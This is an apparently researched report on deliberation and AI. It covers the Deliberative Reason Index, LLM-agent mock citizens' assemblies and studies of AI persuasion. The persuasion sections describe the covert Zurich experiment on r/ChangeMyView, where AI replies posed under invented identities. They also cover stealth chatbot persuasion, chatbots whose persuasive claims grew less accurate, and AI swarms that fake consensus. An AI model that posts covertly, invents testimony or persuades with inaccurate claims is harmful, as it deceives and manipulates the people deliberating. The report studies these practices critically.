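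*DeliberationBench* uses opinion change in deliberative polls as a standard. It compares results on 65 proposals from four large American polls with how conversations with LLMs change people's views on the same topics. The comparison is useful only if the polls changed people's views for good reasons, which we can't tell from the opinion change alone.

*Coherence of preferences* is about whether people's rankings fit together well enough for a vote to produce a stable winner. Suppose the council offers a full evening service, an hourly bus or no bus, and three residents rank the options as follows:

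| Resident | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Full | Hourly | None |
| B | Hourly | None | Full |
| C | None | Full | Hourly |

Two of the three prefer the full service to the hourly bus, two prefer the hourly bus to none, and two prefer no bus to the full service, so each option loses to another in a majority vote. This happens because C ranks both extremes above the compromise. If the discussion persuades C to rank the hourly bus above the full service, the hourly bus beats each alternative by two votes to one.

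Political scientists call a group's rankings *single-peaked* if the options can be arranged in one order, such as from most to least service, so that each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. If everyone's rankings fit such an order, majority voting among an odd number of people can't produce a cycle. Researchers can compare the share of members whose rankings fit one order before and after deliberation. However, a group's rankings can fit one order without its members knowing why the others rank the options as they do.

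### Meta-consensus

Some of what people gain from deliberation doesn't show up in their votes. After an evening's discussion, two neighbours may still disagree about a bus service but know that one gives more weight to the safety of night workers and the other to the council's budget. Deliberative theorists call this higher-level agreement *meta-consensus*. Flechtner defines it as a shared understanding of how the relevant values, beliefs and arguments lead to preferences about what to do.

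Niemeyer and colleagues give the example of an environmentalist who supports nuclear power, to the surprise of a group that trusts her. She explains that she now thinks its risks are smaller than those of the climate change it would help avert. Other members may weigh the two risks differently and still oppose nuclear power. But if they have understood one another, the differences in their support for it should match the differences in how they see the risks.

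A group can also agree on a policy without meta-consensus. Everyone might vote to end the evening bus because the meeting has run late and the most forceful member wants to go home. Judged by the vote count alone, this would be a complete success.

### The Deliberative Reason Index

Niemeyer and colleagues use the Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) to measure what a group gains by deliberating. The index is based on the expectation that the more similarly two people see an issue, the more similar their preferred policies should be. The DRI scores how closely a group fits this pattern.

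One of their cases is a citizens' jury of 12 people in Far North Queensland, Australia, who considered the future of the Bloomfield Track, a road through the Daintree rainforest. In the survey, participants sorted statements from the public debate by how much they agreed. One statement was that erosion from the track was permanently damaging coral reefs, and another was that the track mattered because it gave quick access to remote areas. Participants then ranked five options, from surfacing the road with bitumen to closing it. Surveys for other forums follow the same pattern, usually with 20 to 40 statements and fewer than ten options. People answer in private, so they gain nothing by pretending to agree.

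For each pair of participants, researchers calculate a Spearman correlation, which compares two people's orderings of the same items. It is 1 if the orderings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. Let $c_{ij}$ be the correlation between persons $i$ and $j$ on the considerations and $p_{ij}$ their correlation on the policy options. For a group of $n$ people, which has $N = n(n-1)/2$ pairs, the index is one minus twice the average gap between the two:

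$$\text{DRI} = 1 - \frac{2}{N}\sum_{i<j} \left| c_{ij} - p_{ij} \right|.$$

The score is 1 if no pair has a gap, 0 if the average gap is 0.5, and −1 if the average gap is 1.

Flechtner gives an equivalent formula with a range of −1 to 1, but the lower limit is wrong for small groups. The gap between two people can be as large as 2, when they agree completely on the considerations but rank the policies in opposite orders. A group of just those two would score −3. If five people share all their considerations but split three against two over opposite rankings, six of the ten pairs have a gap of 2, so the average gap is 1.2 and the DRI is −1.4. If the two camps are equal, the score approaches −1 as the group grows.

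The factor of 2 comes from a geometric version of the same calculation. Niemeyer and colleagues plot each pair as a point, with agreement on considerations on one axis and agreement on preferences on the other. They then measure the point's distance from the diagonal where the two are equal. This distance is the gap divided by $\sqrt{2}$. Dividing the average distance by $\sqrt{2}/2$, the conventional maximum for a large group, and rescaling gives the formula above. The error in the stated range matters little in practice because real scores mostly lie between 0 and 1.

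The choice of survey has a larger effect. If members of a group answer at random, their correlations stay fairly close to 0 over 30 statements but vary widely by chance over a short ranking. The formula then gives an average score of roughly 0.1 with five policy options and 0.3 with eight, although nobody has reasoned. Niemeyer and colleagues caution that scores are strictly comparable only when they come from the same survey. Kreia Umbelino and Veri (2026), in *Methods for Deliberation Analysis*, document software that checks whether a group's score is higher than chance would produce. The software offers both the original formula and an adjusted one, so different studies may calculate their scores differently.

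### A worked example

Suppose Asha, Ben and Carol discuss the evening bus. Asha and Ben care most about getting night workers home, and Carol cares most about the council's budget. But before the discussion, Ben ranks the options much as Carol does, because he has heard that the council will pay for taxis if the bus is cut. He then learns that there is no money for taxis and changes his ranking. None of the three changes what they care about.

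| Pair | Considerations, before and after | Preferences before | Gap before | Preferences after | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asha and Ben | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Asha and Carol | −0.5 | −0.3 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.1 |
| Ben and Carol | −0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.5 | 0.1 |

Before the discussion, the gaps add up to 1.4, so the average gap is 0.467 and the DRI is 1 − 2 × 0.467, or about 0.07. Afterwards, the average gap is 0.1 and the DRI is 0.80.

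The group has moved further from consensus. Ben and Carol went from fairly similar rankings to opposed ones, Asha and Carol disagree slightly more than before, and the average correlation on preferences fell from 0.17 to −0.13. The DRI rose because the disagreement about the bus now reflects a real difference in what people care about.

The score doesn't depend on how the gap closed. It would also have closed if Ben had kept his original ranking and persuaded himself that night workers didn't matter much, provided that this brought his considerations into line with Carol's. A persuasive speaker with a false but consistent story could also raise the DRI by getting everyone to accept it. Niemeyer and colleagues consider a similar possibility, that participants unconsciously adopt the experts' view of an issue. They found no sign of it in their cases and argue that balanced information and speakers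 from different sides make it unlikely, but an open thread full of covert AI participants has neither safeguard.

The researchers also choose the survey's considerations in advance. If the cleaner tells the group that the ring road has no pavement, the DRI reflects this only if it changes people's answers to the prewritten statements.

### What human groups gain

Niemeyer and colleagues calculated the DRI for 19 forums, 17 of them mini-publics and all in Western countries. The score rose in 16, and taking part in a forum raised it by 0.113 on average. The Queensland jury had the largest gain, from −0.07 to 0.49. Its members agreed on many considerations from the start, but the researchers argue that misleading claims from both environmental and development interests had kept this agreement from shaping which policy they chose.

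Answering the same survey twice does not seem to make people more consistent, judging by the two control groups, which took the surveys without deliberating. In Uppsala, Sweden, the DRI of two deliberating groups rose by 0.19 and 0.24, while that of the control group fell by 0.12. In an Australian citizens' jury on genome editing, the DRI rose by 0.13, compared with 0.02 in its control group. Each group had only about 20 people, so these figures are imprecise.

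How organisers prepared the group made the most difference. Groups that worked out their own discussion rules tended to gain more than groups that only received a briefing on how to behave, especially when the issue was complex. Longer events did not produce larger gains.

The researchers could use survey answers from only 387 of the 722 people who deliberated. If those who lost interest or felt ignored were less likely to complete the second survey, the measured average gain is too high.

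### Five machines in an assembly

Some researchers and developers propose that LLMs should simulate citizens' deliberation or speak for people who are absent. If so, groups of LLMs should show the kind of gain that human groups do. Flechtner's August 2026 paper tests this with results from a benchmark study called *Can LLMs deliberate?*

In each run, five LLM agents held a mock citizens' assembly on a topic that a real assembly had considered, such as a bridge in Fremantle, Australia, or Swiss healthcare reform. The agents spoke in random order for two rounds, and each could see everything the others had said. They completed the DRI survey before and after deliberating. For the second survey, they saw the transcript and their earlier answers, and the prompt told them to update those answers based on the deliberation.

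The study covered 12 topics and 11 configurations of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview and two Chinese models, Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. It tested some models both with and without extended reasoning, and two configurations mixed models from different developers. In the first of three conditions, agents answered the survey twice without discussion. In the second, they got a basic prompt that told them only to deliberate. In the third, they got a "normative" prompt that asked them to give reasons, consider other perspectives and avoid premature consensus. The study ran each combination five times, for a total of 1,980 runs (11 × 12 × 3 × 5), of which 1,320 included a discussion.

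| Measure | LLM groups | Human groups |
|---|---|---|
| Process quality (AQuA score) | 2.94 | 2.98 |
| Gain in DRI | 0.029 (normative prompt) | 0.099 |
| Diversity before discussion | 6.5 | 18.8 |
| Change in diversity | +0.26 to +0.37 | −1.21 |

The difference in AQuA scores is about a tenth of the spread among the human scores, which come from Europolis. The LLM scores varied much less, probably in part because each one averages over a whole session, while the human scores appear to cover single contributions.

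The LLM agents' gain in DRI was about 30% of the human gain, but both gains are uncertain and their 95% confidence intervals overlap (−0.004 to 0.076 for LLMs, 0.026 to 0.196 for humans). The gains were also measured differently, since the LLM gain is relative to agents that only repeated the survey, while the human gain is a simple before-and-after difference. Correcting for this would probably not reduce the human advantage, judging by the two small control groups that Niemeyer and colleagues report.

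Flechtner's p-value for the normative prompt (the probability of an effect at least this large if the prompt made no difference) is 0.015 after a Holm correction for the number of tests, which is significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. But the confidence interval in the same table includes zero. The two can disagree because the p-value comes from reshuffling the conditions within each topic, so it concerns only these 12 topics, while the interval comes from resampling the topics, so it also reflects how much the result would change with a different set. The normative prompt therefore probably helped on average on these 12 topics, but the data don't establish that it would help on others. The basic prompt's gain was smaller and not significant on either test.

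According to Flechtner, LLM groups did better on concrete local questions than on contested moral ones. Their largest gain on the Deliberative Reason Index (DRI), about 0.24, was on the Fremantle bridge, where the human participants had gained 0.13 according to Niemeyer and colleagues. On begging in Uppsala, the LLM groups' DRI fell, while both deliberating human groups had improved. But none of the effects on single topics remained significant after correction, and Flechtner calls them only suggestive.

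### Too little to disagree about

LLM groups differed most clearly from human groups in diversity, which Flechtner measured as the average distance between two members' sets of survey answers. LLM groups started with about a third of the human level. Groups that mixed models from different developers reached about 9.5, half the human level. In the transcripts, agents acknowledged one another and built on shared ideas, but they rarely defended incompatible positions. When they seemed to differ, they were usually elaborating different parts of the same position.

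Low diversity also complicates the DRI results. If five agents give identical answers before deliberating, every correlation is 1, and so is the DRI. Agents that start out nearly alike may therefore have little room to improve. Flechtner's explanation is that the models start with a shared understanding that human groups have to build. Because the models seldom had different views to integrate, the small gain doesn't show that they are bad at integrating them.

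Flechtner also stresses that human groups converged during deliberation while LLM groups diverged slightly. Both changes were small, about 6% of the starting diversity for people and 4 to 6% for LLMs. Groups that start close together also have less room to converge. The difference in starting diversity is much stronger evidence than the difference in the direction of change.

Flechtner tried to give the agents different views in a pilot of 60 deliberations, covering three topics and two models. He sorted real assembly participants into five clusters by their considerations, had an LLM describe each cluster's outlook, and gave each of the five agents one of the descriptions. Diversity rose from 7.5 to 27.7, well above the human level. It may have overshot partly because each cluster got one agent regardless of its size. On the future of energy, the clusters contained 1, 2, 2, 10 and 14 people,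 so one of the five agents represented a single unusual participant.

This extra diversity did not raise the DRI, which fell by a non-significant 0.058 (p = 0.456). Agreement on considerations rose by 0.066 (p = 0.039), while agreement on preferences hardly changed. In the human groups, agreement on considerations rose by 0.077 and agreement on preferences by 0.104.

Flechtner interprets this as the reverse of what people do, with LLMs adjusting their considerations to match their preferences. The results don't support that interpretation well. Agreement on considerations rose slightly more in the human groups than in the LLM groups, so people did not keep their considerations fixed. If the LLMs had been adjusting their considerations to match their preferences, the DRI should also have risen. The p-value of 0.039 appears to be uncorrected, and a Holm correction across the three outcomes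 would raise it to about 0.12.

The safer conclusion is that the agents' policy preferences did not converge the way people's do. Even this lack of convergence may partly reflect the prompt, which told each agent to adopt its assigned viewpoint "consistently" in the surveys and the discussion. An agent that followed this instruction would have had little freedom to change its mind.

*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) builds groups made up entirely of AI agents from a 2017 deliberative poll on South Korea's Shin-Kori nuclear reactors and compares them with the real panel at each stage. It also distinguishes the total change in agents' answers after a discussion from the part caused by other agents, since an agent could, for example, change its answers because it has just written out its own argument. The study concludes that looking like real deliberation, matching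 the population's views and showing change caused by other agents are separate properties. Flechtner's condition without discussion rules out random drift between surveys, but not agents persuading themselves by writing out their arguments.

Discussion among LLMs can improve their answers to some questions. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) had groups of three small models from different developers estimate how many disks were in a jar, rate research papers, look for sabotage by an AI agent and forecast World Cup results. On all four tasks, the groups' agreed answers were more accurate than the average of independent ones. Groups made up of copies of a single model, tested on the jar and paper-rating tasks, did not benefit. These tasks had answers to check against, but a question such as whether to allow begging does not, so agreement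 between machines can't show that they have settled it well. Still, both studies indicate that participants have to differ for deliberation to work.

More capable models have appeared since Flechtner's tests. They may do better, particularly if developers train them to represent a wider range of views, but greater general ability alone may not be enough.

### One model's answers beside people's

Flechtner reports that in 2025 Kreia Umbelino and Veri individually gave 54 LLMs the DRI surveys from 24 human deliberations and compared each model's answers with those of the 526 participants. The average DRI was 0.18 for the models and 0.34 for the people, and the people scored higher in 19 of the 24 cases. Newer models and those with extended reasoning did not do systematically better.

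The results varied a lot around the average. The people consistently outperformed only 23 of the 54 models, and the rest did about as well as people on average. In some cases where the models matched the people, the people had scored unusually low.

The models also started at a disadvantage. The human participants answered after the deliberation, when they had heard the same experts and one another. The models had neither taken part nor read a transcript. A person who missed the event might also have given answers that fitted poorly with the group's. A fairer test would compare the models with people from the same town who had not attended, or give the models the briefing and the transcript first.

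Still, the result counts against using an unprepared model to speak for absent citizens. On average, its answers would connect reasons with policies differently than those citizens would after deliberating.

### From machine groups to mixed ones

Most of the AI systems described in this report take part in discussions with people, so groups of five LLMs are a poor model of those discussions. In a mixed group, people bring the disagreement that the LLM groups lacked. An AI facilitator can prompt a quiet member to explain her views without having any of its own. An AI system that would add nothing to a group of its copies could still give people an argument they hadn't considered, or persuade them to abandon a good one.

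Flechtner acknowledges that his study did not test groups of people and machines together. He accepts several supporting uses of LLMs, including translation, summaries of information and prompts for reflection, but objects mainly to treating LLM contributions as independent reasoning. He also proposes using a measure like the DRI to evaluate AI mediators, which are usually judged by whether participants like their statements.

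His results apply most directly where machines replace people. An official who simulates an assembly with LLMs to save money could get a polite, well-argued transcript from agents that agreed from the start. The same problem could arise in an online forum if most of its active accounts were bots running on similar models. The results apply much less to a human group with one AI participant.

To test how an AI affects what a group gains by deliberating, organisers could randomly assign the small groups within a citizens' assembly to deliberate with or without one, and give everyone the DRI survey before and after. They should calculate the score from the people's answers alone, because in a group of five people and one machine, five of the 15 pairs include the machine, so its answers could change the score even if the people had learned nothing. Knowledge questions and a follow-up survey some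 months later would help show whether any gain came from the discussion and whether it lasted.

### Why comment threads lack a DRI score

Researchers could not simply run the same experiment in an open comment thread, because the DRI compares the same people's answers at two times and so needs a fixed group, a start and an end. In a thread of 400 commenters, researchers would have to get all 400 to rate 30 statements before they knew they would comment, and again after they had stopped reading. That would be difficult, though a computer could easily handle the 79,800 pairs.

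People who leave also distort the score. In one of the climate forums that Niemeyer and colleagues studied, the most committed climate sceptics left when they saw that their views would not prevail, and the group's reasoning then improved. Organisers of an assembly know who has dropped out and can take this into account, but angry or discouraged people leave online threads all the time, and a survey of those who remained could show a gain even if no one had reconsidered anything. Covert AI participants could also distort the results by filling in the questionnaires.

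Researchers could calculate the DRI of a thread's users from a single survey, since the formula needs only one set of answers. The result would show how well the users' reasons and preferences fit together at that moment, but not what the discussion had contributed. Researchers could also have an LLM infer each commenter's considerations and preferences from the comments. This method would have the same problem as process scores, because a chatbot that writes a person's comment also supplies reasons that fit the comment's conclusion.

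A more promising approach is to recruit a panel, survey its members, and randomly assign some of them to read and post in a real forum for a few weeks while the others stay away. Everyone would then take the survey again. Comparing the two groups would show how the forum affects people like the panel's members, but not how it affects its regular users, who chose to be there and may have been debating the same issues for years.

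## Persuasion, and how it differs from deliberation

Surveying people before and after they join a forum would show whether their views had changed, but not why. A resident who now wants to keep the evening bus may have learned that the ring road has no pavement. Or a poster who never stops replying may have worn her down, or a fake account may have fooled her. Many critics of AI participation expect machines to be good at changing minds, and worry that they will do it in ways that have little to do with deliberation.

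### Persuasion, manipulation and deliberation

*Persuasion* is an attempt to bring someone to a view the persuader has already chosen. A councillor is persuading residents if she shows them passenger counts to win their support for ending the evening service on route 14. *Manipulation* is influence that works only as long as people don't see how it works. The councillor would be manipulating residents if she posted as a retired bus driver and claimed she never had more than two passengers after eight. *Deliberative change* happens when people revise a view because of reasons they have examined, in an exchange where the other side might also change its mind.

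Persuasion and deliberation overlap, because persuaders often supply the reasons that a group then weighs. A useful test for manipulation is whether people would keep their new view after learning what had caused it. Residents who find out that the councillor wanted to save money all along can still check her passenger counts, but if they find out that the bus driver doesn't exist, they have no reason to rely on his testimony. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) similarly argues that covert influence is wrong because its purpose is concealed.

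People can't always apply this test to themselves. In an online shopping experiment, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), a chatbot steered participants towards certain products. Nearly two in three could not identify the promoted products even with a warning and labels. Steered participants stood by their choices as often as unsteered ones, and most still did after learning about the persuasion. This may only show that people dislike giving up a choice they have made.

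### The argument against machine persuasion

The case that persuasive machines harm deliberation runs as follows:

1. Deliberation requires that people's views change for reasons they can examine.
2. Machine-written arguments change views at least as well as human ones.
3. They often do so by means that people can't readily examine.
4. Machine-written arguments therefore degrade deliberation.

The first premise is nearly a definition, so most of the dispute is about the evidence for the second and third. The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that the human arguments these machines compete with are easier to examine.

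### The experiment on r/ChangeMyView

People on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit community of almost four million users, post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. If a reply changes the poster's view, even in part, the poster awards it a "delta". From November 2024 to March 2025, a team at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written replies there. The team's accounts posted 1,783 comments and earned 137 deltas, according to the technology news site The Decoder.

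*Can AI Change Your View?*, the team's draft, describes the method. For each post, LLMs wrote 16 possible replies and another LLM picked the best in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the winner for harmful content, and an account posted it after a delay of around 15 minutes. The team randomly assigned each post to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the models saw only the post. In the personalised condition, they also saw the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another LLM had guessed from up to 100 earlier posts and comments. In the third, the replies came from a model fine-tuned on comments that had won deltas.

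| Replies | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | 17% | 12–23% |
| Personalised AI | 18% | 13–25% |
| AI tuned to the community | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human baseline | 3% | 2–3% |

The team concluded that its AI replies were three to six times as persuasive as human ones. Guessing people's personal details made no detectable difference. But some replies used invented identities, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The community's moderators listed these in a statement reproduced in AI Incident Database's *META* (2025). Like the fake bus driver, these invented people offered testimony that was not based on anyone's experience.

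The comparison with humans is weak because the human baseline covers everyone who replied directly to a post, including people who quickly wrote a sentence, while each AI reply was the best of 16 drafts. The team partly addressed this by comparing its results with those of individual users who had written at least 30 comments. The personalised replies did better than 99% of these users, and better than 98% of those who had also earned at least 30 deltas.

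The choice of posts is a bigger problem. The team skipped posts that required knowledge of recent events, then dropped 583 of its 1,061 posts because they had been deleted. If unpersuaded posters were more likely to delete their posts, the AI's success rate on the remaining 478 is too high. The draft describes no matching exclusions for the human comments. The raw totals give a lower rate of 7.7% (137 of 1,783), but they aren't comparable with the human baseline either, because it credits a comment with any delta awarded later in its thread.

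Deltas also have an advantage over the opinion scales in most persuasion experiments, because posters award them for particular arguments. In the draft's example, a human discussion about teachers' pay, a poster gave a delta to someone who raised factors the poster had ignored, which is what deliberation is supposed to do. Nobody can tell how many of the 137 deltas were given for reasons like this and how many were given for an invented life story.

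The community bans undisclosed AI comments, and the team told the moderators only after it had finished posting. The team apologised for breaking the rules but argued that disclosure would have made the study impossible and that the question was important enough to justify breaking them. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* reports that Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, called the study "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen".

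404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, but that its advice was not binding. The moderators also objected that the team had switched from arguments based on values to personalised ones without consulting the committee again. In the prompt for guessing personal details, the researchers even told the LLM that the users had consented. The university issued the lead researcher a formal warning but at first defended publication, arguing that the insights were important and the risks minimal. Reddit announced legal demands, and the researchers decided not to publish.

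Sara Gilbert, who studies online communities at Cornell University, asked whether r/ChangeMyView could still serve its purpose if its users no longer trusted that they were talking to people. Someone who suspects every stranger of being a bot has less reason to take a surprising personal story seriously, even if it is true.

### A contest with professional persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that machines match human persuaders. The study randomly assigned people in the UK to a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader on the same ten policy issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and a control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

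AI moved people 8.2 points further than ordinary crowd workers did, 5.9 points further than professional canvassers and 4.6 points further than elite debaters, four of whom were world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues themselves, done about eight hours of paid research and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000. Some of them then practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at each point in their earlier conversations, but they still trailed it by 4.1 points.

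The AI's advantage over the coached debaters came from writing longer messages faster. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers restricted the AI to human speed and length, its lead disappeared. The claim that AI changes views at least as well as people therefore holds for text conversations, even when the people are skilled persuaders.

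### What makes a chatbot persuasive

An earlier study from an overlapping team shows which methods make a chatbot more persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults each talk with one of 19 LLMs that tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. They varied the model's size, training, instructions and information about the person. They also had an LLM with web access rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims from the conversations. On a subset of the claims, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

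One kind of training used a *reward model*, which learned from 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot generated at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to change the person's mind the most.

| Change | Gain in persuasion (points) | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Instruct the model to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 | Accurate claims fell from 78% to 62% for one version of GPT-4o, compared with other instructions |
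| Add a reward model to open-source models | 2.3 | Fell by 2.2 points |
| Use a newer version of GPT-4o | 3.5 | Fell by 12.5 points |
| Use ten times as much computing power to train a model | 1.6 | Rose among models with the same later training |

Training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and instructions raised it by as much as 27%. Personal information added only 0.4 points, which fits the Zurich result. Some methods that human campaigners use, such as framing an issue in terms of the listener's moral values, worked worse than telling the model to be persuasive.

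The methods that made chatbots more persuasive mostly worked by adding checkable claims to the conversation. Each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. The researchers estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive settings would shift opinion by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average chatbot they tested. It would make 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate, while the average chatbot made 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. That is more than six inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one.

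The inaccuracy seems to be a by-product. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

These findings partly support the claim that machines evade examination and partly count against it. Chatbots persuade by making factual claims, which is closer to deliberation than exploiting someone's fears would be. But people respond to these claims without being able to judge them. In the 2026 contest, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and the other person's sense that the persuader had made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. Anyone could look up a single claim, but the AI made about 37 per conversation, and a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

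The number of claims also predicted which human persuaders did best, so the machines are doing more of what good debaters do. In a parliament or a citizens' assembly, an opponent gets to reply and an expert can correct a false figure, but nobody does this in a private chat. The damage to deliberation therefore probably depends at least as much on whether anyone can answer the argument as on whether a machine wrote it.

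Most comments in a thread are also less persuasive than these conversations. In the *Levers* study, talking with an AI was 41 to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message from one. A covert AI participant has to keep replying to get the full persuasive effect, and each reply gives other users another chance to contradict it.

### What lasts, and what reaches people

Much of the opinion change fades after these conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that 36 to 42% of the effect remained after a month. When the 2026 team contacted its participants again after a median of ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4. An effect of 1.9 points could still matter in a close vote.

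Experiments also guarantee that the conversation takes place. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a general-purpose chatbot and paid 3,160 American voters to use it. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view on universal basic income (a regular payment from the government to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

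The eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, where 0.2 counts as a small effect. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, those shifts would equal 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

Many people in the stealth group never saw the covert arguments. After five weeks, only a third had had a conversation that mentioned basic income. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page, but 40% of the group still never encountered the subject. Subtle persuasion could work when people discussed the relevant topic. In a side experiment that paid people to discuss social media, a chatbot with similar instructions moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations.

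This is reassuring about chatbots as personal assistants, but less so about forums. People post their views on r/ChangeMyView because they want strangers to argue with them, so a covert AI there can start arguing right away. Forums for deliberation may be easier targets for covert persuasion than ordinary chats.

### Whether disclosure helps

Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required providers to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI system. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested the effect of such a notice by having 1,500 UK adults talk with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies on behalf of a campaign. One group got no notice, a second saw a prominent "AI-generated" label, and a third saw the label along with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its goal.

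Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without a notice, 13.1 with the label and 6.3 with the instructions. The label made no difference because people already knew they had been talking to an AI. At least 98% of every group recognised this, including those who saw no label. People who saw the instructions argued back more and rated the campaign's methods as less acceptable.

Learning that a speaker has an agenda can make people dismiss sound arguments, so the 6.3 points that remained after disclosure may not be the part that people had good reason to accept. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) tested warnings that an LLM was politically biased, in conversations about people's misconceptions. Those who got the stronger warning found the LLM less persuasive and were less willing to have an AI challenge their opinions again. In two studies with 3,208 people,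 *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that even a general warning about AI persuasion gave some protection.

These warnings make people more resistant to persuasion, but not necessarily more discerning. To test for discernment, researchers could have the chatbot make accurate claims to some people and inaccurate ones to others, and see whether disclosure mainly makes the inaccurate ones less persuasive.

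### Fabricated consensus

AI can also influence people without winning an argument, by making a view look popular. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warn about *swarms*, large numbers of AI-controlled accounts that work towards a common goal with little human supervision. Each account keeps its own identity and memory, varies its tone and adapts to how people react. Older bot networks were easier to detect because they posted near-identical messages.

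Posting through several accounts works because it is often sensible to treat other people's opinions as evidence, provided they formed them independently. Suppose a resident thinks it equally likely that many or few people depend on the evening bus, and that each independent comment in its favour should double the odds that many do. After five such comments the odds are 32 to 1, so she should be about 97% sure. If one operator runs all five accounts, the five comments count as at most one, so the odds are at most 2 to 1 and she should be no more than about 67% sure, but she will be far more confident than that if she doesn't know about the operator.

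Fact-checking can't prevent a resident from counting five machine-written comments as the views of five neighbours, since every argument in them could be accurate. An AI label is more useful here than it was in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, because a resident who knows that machines wrote the comments won't make that mistake. The two researchers caution that their results don't show whether labels help in social media feeds, where readers may not know who wrote a post.

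AI agents may also shape what a group agrees on without arguing for anything. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) studied how groups of people and LLM agents settle on shared conventions. The agents influenced which expressions the group adopted, even though they had no special role. Their influence built up through many small adaptations that each made sense at the time, and the resulting consensus may look from the outside like one that people reached by themselves. But agreeing on an expression is much easier than giving up a political belief, so the effect on political opinions could be far weaker.

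Evidence from real campaigns is less alarming so far. Schroeder and colleagues themselves cite research on Russia's 2016 Twitter operation, in which 1% of users saw 70% of the content and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues attribute some of the operation's limits to its reliance on human operators, and they expect AI to help remove those limits.

A case from October 2026 suggests that making text easier to produce isn't enough to win an audience. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes an Iranian campaign that the company had removed from ChatGPT. The operators had generated batches of comments on political topics in English and Persian, which drew relatively few likes, views or replies, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). The same operators did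 better with an old technique, inventing seven journalists and placing nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost two million Facebook followers. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) adds that, across the campaigns OpenAI examined, planting stories in established media appeared to reach more people than fake social media accounts did.

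This shows that attention can still be scarce when text is nearly free, but it doesn't refute the forecast, which concerns swarms that remember, coordinate and adapt, not batches of comments. OpenAI can also report only the campaigns it catches. Covert accounts do better where readers are already paying attention. The Zurich accounts collected more than 10,000 points of "karma", Reddit's measure of reputation, and the team reported that no user suspected the comments were AI-generated. A town's online forum or a government consultation may be similarly exposed, because a handful of accounts can look like a large share of the public there.

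Fear of AI swarms can also do damage. Real grassroots campaigns produce sudden bursts of similar comments too, and Schroeder and colleagues warn that people could discredit genuine opponents by accusing them of being bots. If forty residents all write in about the same bus on the same evening, they may have trouble proving that they are real people.

### When a machine supplies a missing reason

Defenders of AI-generated arguments reply that people often deliberate badly because they lack relevant facts. For example, an AI participant, labelled as such, might point out that a neighbouring town replaced its evening buses with a minibus that people book by phone, and link to the published costs. A resident who changes her mind after reading the figures does so for a reason she has examined, regardless of whether a person or a machine found it.

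The *Levers* results give this reply some support. Hackenburg and colleagues rated 81% of the chatbots' claims as accurate. Training open-source models on examples of persuasive conversations raised the share of accurate claims by 4.9 points without making the models less persuasive. Since made-up information didn't make the chatbots more persuasive, a campaign would probably lose little persuasive power by being honest. Velez and colleagues also cite nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations.

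Whether machine arguments leave the public better informed depends on what they replace. In the contest with debaters, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less so. Hackenburg and colleagues note that much existing political advocacy is selective or misleading, so a fairly accurate machine could improve on it.

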